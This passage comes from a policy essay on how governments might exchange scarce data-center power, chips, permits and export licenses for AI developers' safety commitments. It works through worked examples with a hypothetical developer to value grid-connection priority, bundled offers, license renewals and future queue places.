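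Some shortages end before a government can finish writing a rule. If a government had started writing a rule about H100s in July 2023 and taken 13 months, it would have finished in August 2024, four months after the wait for Nvidia's AI GPUs had fallen to 8–12 weeks. The grid rules have had a similar problem, because by early 2026 some developers had begun to worry more about chips than power.

The bottleneck can move within a year, even though factories and transformers take several, because the binding constraint is whichever input is furthest behind. It can change without any input becoming plentiful. If a substation that a utility ordered years ago opens this spring, a developer can go from lacking power to lacking chips, while its neighbors still wait for power. Chips seem more likely to be the bottleneck in 2027. TSMC expects supply to be even tighter than in 2026, and it sent a team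 to check on American power supplies and data center construction, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*.

Governments can move quickly when an offer or a threat consists only of paperwork. In June, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with its export controls. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that Stargate's Abilene site got its first permit for on-site turbines within two weeks of applying. But more than a year after the European Union announced its plan to support large AI data centers, which it calls Gigafactories, no construction had begun under the plan.

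### A year later: 500 MW of power and chips for 400 MW

The invented developer from earlier had chips for 300 MW but power for only 200 MW. Suppose that a year later its utility has finished ahead of schedule and connected 500 MW. The developer now has chips for 400 MW and finished halls for 700 MW, so it can run

min(400, 500, 700) = 400 MW.

The government offers the developer priority for another 100 MW of power. Even with 600 MW connected, the developer could run only 400 MW, so the offer is worth nothing to it today. A year earlier, the same 100 MW would have increased its compute by half.

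The extra power may still be useful for next year's chips. Suppose the developer has firm orders that will bring in 20 MW of chips a month. Its chips will need all 500 MW after five months and 600 MW after ten. If the ordinary queue would deliver the extra 100 MW in a year, priority lets the developer use an average of 50 MW for five months and then all 100 MW for two, a total of 450 megawatt-months. Using all of it for the whole year would be 1,200. In the Carnegie model a year's delay costs $550 million per 100 MW, so priority would be worth roughly

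450 ÷ 1,200 × $550 million = $206 million.

If the chips arrived at half that rate, the developer wouldn't need more than 500 MW for the first ten months. It would use only 20 megawatt-months of the extra power before the ordinary queue delivered it, so priority would be worth about $9 million. A delay at a chip factory in Taiwan can therefore remove most of the value of priority for a grid connection in Ohio.

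The $206 million could also be too low, because the Carnegie model assumes that a developer whose site is late also pays for its chips later. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that longer contracts may set chip delivery dates in advance, and chips could then sit in warehouses when power is late. If 100 MW of chips brings in nearly $200 million a month, 450 megawatt-months of idle chips would cost the developer up to $900 million in revenue, unless it could rent powered space elsewhere.

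The government could get this value by promising the connection for five months from now, when the developer will first need it, and letting another customer use the capacity until then.

### Bundling several inputs

A government that offers several inputs together is more likely to include the one that is scarce when the deal takes effect. The inputs can also be worth more together than apart. For this developer, another 100 MW of power adds no compute by itself, and chips for another 200 MW add only 100 MW of compute before the power runs out, but the two together add 200 MW.

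The United Kingdom's AI Growth Zones are a partial example. They combine discounted electricity with faster planning approval and grid connections that the government hopes to speed up by as much as five years.

One drawback of a bundle is that the government also gives away inputs the developer doesn't need yet, which other customers might have used. A bundle also requires several authorities to agree, and one late approval can hold up the whole deal. In the United States, the most likely failure is that the bundle contains no chips. Washington could try to direct chips to particular developers under the Defense Production Act, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that giving some customers priority for scarce parts could misfire in a fast-moving industry. TSMC also might not cooperate, since Wei told investors that it doesn't "play favorites among our customers".

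A more realistic American bundle would combine federal land, permits and help with power plants, plus an export license if the developer also wants a foreign site. The United Arab Emirates could more easily combine land and power, though not chips.

### Permissions that developers need again

A developer usually needs only one grid connection for a site, but it needs new export licenses as it buys new chips for a foreign campus, so the Commerce Department can update its safety terms over time. Nvidia has said it will release new chips every year instead of every two, so developers may apply more often, and some of their applications will come during a chip shortage.

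The drawback of this approach is uncertainty. A 4% chance of losing a $10 billion data center at renewal would cancel out the $399 million gain from an early grid connection. Companies also avoid permissions they can't rely on. Nvidia decided to switch production when sales of H200s to China stalled in March 2026. A person familiar with the decision, quoted by CNAS, said the company had to move on to what it could achieve "with certainty". A government would do better to threaten something smaller than closure, such as refusing to license a site's next expansion.

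Renewal could easily become a formality, though. Few officials would shut down a gigawatt campus over a late security audit, and a developer that knows this has little reason to finish the audit on time. It could also stock up on chips before a renewal it expects to be difficult.

### An offer that waits for a shortage

Officials could write the terms in advance and agree with developers on what would trigger them, so that most of the slow legal work was done before the shortage began. For electricity, the trigger might be that 10% of a developer's chips had been without power for three months while none of its powered data halls stood empty. An auditor would have to check this.

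That sign would appear too late for the developer in the example. A tenth of its chips would lack power after almost eight months, so the offer would start after almost eleven, only about five weeks before the developer would get the same power through the ordinary queue. A sign based on scheduled chip deliveries would appear sooner, but it would be less reliable because buyers often place duplicate orders during a shortage.

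The government spends little to prepare such an offer, and loses only staff time and legal fees if the shortage never comes. But the offer must be something officials can deliver at once, such as a permit or a place in the queue. If they order a transformer only when the sign appears, it will arrive about two and a half years later.

Developers may also have made other arrangements by then. Chevron ordered seven large gas turbines about two years before it signed the contract to sell their electricity to Microsoft, according to Global Data Center Hub. A company that prepares this early won't make many concessions to get emergency help.

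### Bargaining over future supply

Since companies already reserve turbines and chip production years ahead, a government could offer them future grid capacity in the same way. It might promise a connection in 2029 in return for security work that starts now. This timing suits the exchange because the strongest security will also take developers years to build.

A developer will value a promise less if the benefit is years away. Getting 100 MW one year early is worth $550 million to a developer with no on-site power option, but if that benefit is two years away, it is worth about $490 million today at the Carnegie model's 6% discount rate. If the developer thinks there is an even chance that a new administration will cancel the deal, the promise is worth only $245 million. That doubt is reasonable, given how quickly President Trump dropped President Biden's chip rule and land order. A contract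 that compensated the developer for a broken promise would be worth more, but could cost taxpayers a lot.

Future places in the queue would also attract speculators. Industry insiders told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that two-thirds of data center power requests "vanish" when developers have to pay, so the government should charge a deposit. The researchers also suggest letting companies trade their places so that electricity goes to the most valuable projects. The safety terms would then have to pass to the buyer, or a developer that had promised nothing could buy a place.

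Bargaining over future supply is probably the best of these approaches for electricity, because the waits are long and developers plan around them. For exported chips, terms tied to each new license look stronger. An offer held until a shortage occurs takes little work to prepare, so it can serve as a backup.

### Ending a shortage or trading on it

Many officials would rather end a shortage than bargain over it, often because they want to stay ahead of China. But a government that speeds up access for everyone has less to trade later. In the earlier 100 MW example, an immediate connection was worth $399 million to a developer when the ordinary queue took a year. If the government cut everyone's wait to three months, an immediate connection would be worth only $178 million.

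The US government is already trying to speed up access to electricity for everyone. Sorg and Paullin (2026) report in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* that FERC's June orders put grid operators on a "short leash". In September the Energy Department committed $1.9 billion to 31 projects, partly to get more power out of existing lines, according to Tuddenham.

Demand may outgrow these efforts. Tuddenham describes a Johns Hopkins University study projecting that the United States will be almost 15% short of transformers over the next four years if demand stays high, but will have enough if demand grows modestly. But even a severe shortage might not help a government bargain. Yury Dvorkin, who conducted the study with a doctoral student, expects transformers to go first to whoever pays the most. Officials would have no say in who gets them unless they bought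 transformers themselves or ordered manufacturers to favor certain customers.

Supporters of faster construction can reply that speed is what the government can offer in a bargain. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that governments able to shorten approval times have a lot of freedom in their bargains with developers. They propose fast lanes for projects that meet conditions such as using clean energy or paying for grid upgrades. The electrical engineer Savalia (2026), in *What data center developers need to know about FERC's large load directives*, expects power to come sooner for customers ready to cut their use when the grid is strained. A fast lane with safety conditions could still get data centers running sooner than the ordinary queue, so it wouldn't have to slow the country down.

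That reply works if the government reserves the extra speed for developers that accept its terms. President Trump's data center order instead offered faster permits without asking for any safety commitment. A government that wants both faster construction and safety commitments should get the commitments first, because it can't easily withdraw faster permits after granting them.

Officials who rely on a fast lane also have less reason to fix the ordinary queue, because developers will make concessions to use the fast lane only while that queue is slow. Factories and housing projects may be waiting in it too. Adding new supply and reserving it for developers that accept the terms would avoid much of this problem. The government could have done that with the funding for gas plants at Portsmouth. But it would have to be willing to sell the power to someone else if a developer refused, which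 is hard for officials who believe they are in a race.
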